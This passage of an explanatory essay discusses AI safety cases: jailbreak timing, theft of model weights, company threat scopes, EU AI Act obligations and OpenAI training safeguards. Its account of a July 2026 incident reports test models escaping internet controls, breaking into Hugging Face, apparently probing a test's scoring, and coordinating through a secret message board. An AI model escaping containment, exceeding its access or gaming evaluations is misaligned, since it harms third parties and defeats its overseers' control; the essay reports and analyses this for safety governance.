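Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month response time as arbitrary, and the three-month delay depends on the example's settings. The simulation assumes that a jailbreak does not change how many people make attempts, but news of an easy method might attract more people. They leave for future work the harms that take only days, which probably include many cyberattacks.

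### Stolen model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights (its parameters) can remove the safeguards, just as users of an open-weight model can. In the example, the figures for an assistant without safeguards would apply to novices who obtained a stolen copy.

Clymer and colleagues address deliberate attack under the claim that the safeguards will stay in place. Apart from the company's own commitments, their evidence is that nobody outside the company "seems likely to be motivated and capable of removing safeguards". This is probably the weakest part of the case. It leaves out employees, and a state that wanted the model's abilities would have a motive to steal the weights. Some states also have skilled hackers.

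A real safety case could delegate protection of the model weights to the company's security team, with a stated threat model and test results reported back for use in the safety case. Otherwise, a careful measurement of how long a jailbreak takes may depend on an unexamined assumption that no one will steal the weights.

### Which attackers companies say they cover

When Anthropic activated stronger protections, called ASL-3, in May 2025, it said its measures against misuse covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It did not aim to stop jailbreaks that work for only a few requests, or to withhold single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. Against theft of model weights, it aimed to stop criminals, terrorist groups and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company.

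The measures against misuse protect against state attackers only as long as nobody steals the model, because a state that steals the weights can bypass them. A narrow scope like this is still much more useful than a general promise of security, because readers can see who has to deal with the threats it leaves out. The NRC, a regulator, sets a similar limit for nuclear plants in its design basis threat, whereas Anthropic set its own.

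OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, limits its scope partly by the size of the harm. It concentrates on "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though OpenAI says its safeguards also address many smaller harms. For biological and chemical weapons, the framework's "High" level covers helping novices make known weapons, and its "Critical" level includes helping experts develop new ones. OpenAI narrows the scope further in its GPT-5.6 system card by assuming that attackers need repeated help.

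Such statements are hard to compare because companies describe jailbreaks differently. When Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreak severity, along with an account of the cyber safeguards on its Fable 5 model, it wrote that there was no agreed framework for describing how serious a jailbreak is. It also invited outside researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks for review. Until companies agree on a scale, one company's "no serious jailbreaks" may mean something different from another's.

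### The EU AI Act

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, require some of this work. Article 15 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. These systems must be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to change how the system is used or what it produces. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against tampering with training data or ready-made model components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidential information.

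A job applicant who hides instructions to the model in a CV seems to fit this description. A poisoner who asks a chatbot a plain question doesn't fit it well, because they are allowed to use the chatbot and haven't exploited a weakness in it. Most general chatbots are also not high-risk systems under the Act.

Article 15 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover.

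Article 55 is more relevant to large chatbots because it applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers must evaluate these models by state-of-the-art methods, and must carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously, for example by jailbreaking it. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, including theft of the model's weights.

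Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Neither article requires a safety case or sets a pass mark for the tests. A company could document that its testers found a jailbreak in ten minutes, and it would still have to decide for itself what to do about it. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with Article 55, requires signatories to state which attackers their security measures are meant to stop, including insiders.

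The Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's policy for complying with the Act and a similar American law, applies to its released models and to some internal uses, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. Coverage before release matters because the best-known AI intrusion of 2026 began inside a company's own tests.

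### An intrusion with no outside attacker

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible. The models were running with reduced safeguards, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

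Accounts differ on why the models did it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to a test called ExploitGym. METR, a research organisation that studies AI risks, and Redwood Research examined the incident for OpenAI. METR concluded in August that the agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) seemed mainly to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked.

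The independent evidence covers only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May, so outsiders depend largely on the company's own account for the earlier weeks. That account is unflattering. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

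The older distinctions between safety and security are hard to apply here. No person intended the break-in, which suggests a safety failure, but the models searched for and exploited weaknesses as a human intruder would. By the system-and-environment test, it was a safety failure for OpenAI and a security failure for Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that it was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as of security. Leveson's definition of safety avoids the problem because it includes losses from any cause.

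The incident also shows why a company can't treat the barriers around a capable model like the chemical reactor's independent channels, because the model can look for a way through each one in turn. In July, agents worked together through a secret message board, so one agent's discovery could help the others.

Neither of the two published arguments would have covered the July incident. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues still called attacks by AI systems acting on their own "speculative", and suggested adding them later if the concern became more pressing. Clymer and colleagues used the assistant's inability to cause large-scale harm autonomously as evidence. The July incident didn't cause harm on that scale, so it doesn't refute their claim about a 2025 assistant, but the same claim about newer models needs much stronger evidence.

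Both arguments also concern the decision to release a model, and this intrusion happened before any release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that in established industries, a safety case begins when development starts and continues until the system goes out of use. An AI company could follow this practice and include the model itself in the threat model for each stage, with the access and tools it has at that stage. The company would then have to explain why a test can run without protections that it considers necessary for customers. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe.

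### Safety cases for training

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI proposed guidelines under the title *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They concern reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. Before a company starts such training on one of its most advanced models, the team would submit a structured safety argument to several senior managers, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says that each should be able to veto the training. The managers in charge of the training would be responsible for the safety argument and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews.

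The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes three kinds of safeguard in the proposal:

- Alignment training would avoid rewarding models for cheating, for example by removing tasks with flaws that a model can exploit.
- Containment would keep models in isolated test environments, which the company would check by having partly trained versions of the new model try to escape.
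- Monitoring would watch for dangerous actions, keep records that nobody can alter, and pause the training automatically if an urgent alert could lead to harm.

The proposal meets part of the earlier test for delegation because it names the people responsible and gives them a document to judge. But the managers with a veto all work for the company that wants to finish the training. An outside reviewer with access to the same evidence would make the arrangement more convincing.

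The proposal covers only reinforcement learning and excludes model use inside the company and by customers. The July intrusion happened during evaluations. A company that read the guidelines narrowly could therefore prepare a safety case for its training runs and leave out the kind of evaluation that led to the intrusion.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November it said it had introduced them into its own process. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI adds that it should not rely on isolated environments alone to contain highly capable models, and that it considers training without live internet access the responsible approach. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out so staff can find weaknesses first.

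OpenAI has also set much shorter response times than the month in the safeguards argument. Help Net Security reported in August that the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert involved a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. An hour suits the speed of a cyberattack much better than a month does, but it helps only if monitoring detects the attack.

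On 30 November OpenAI proposed requiring the whole industry to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards.
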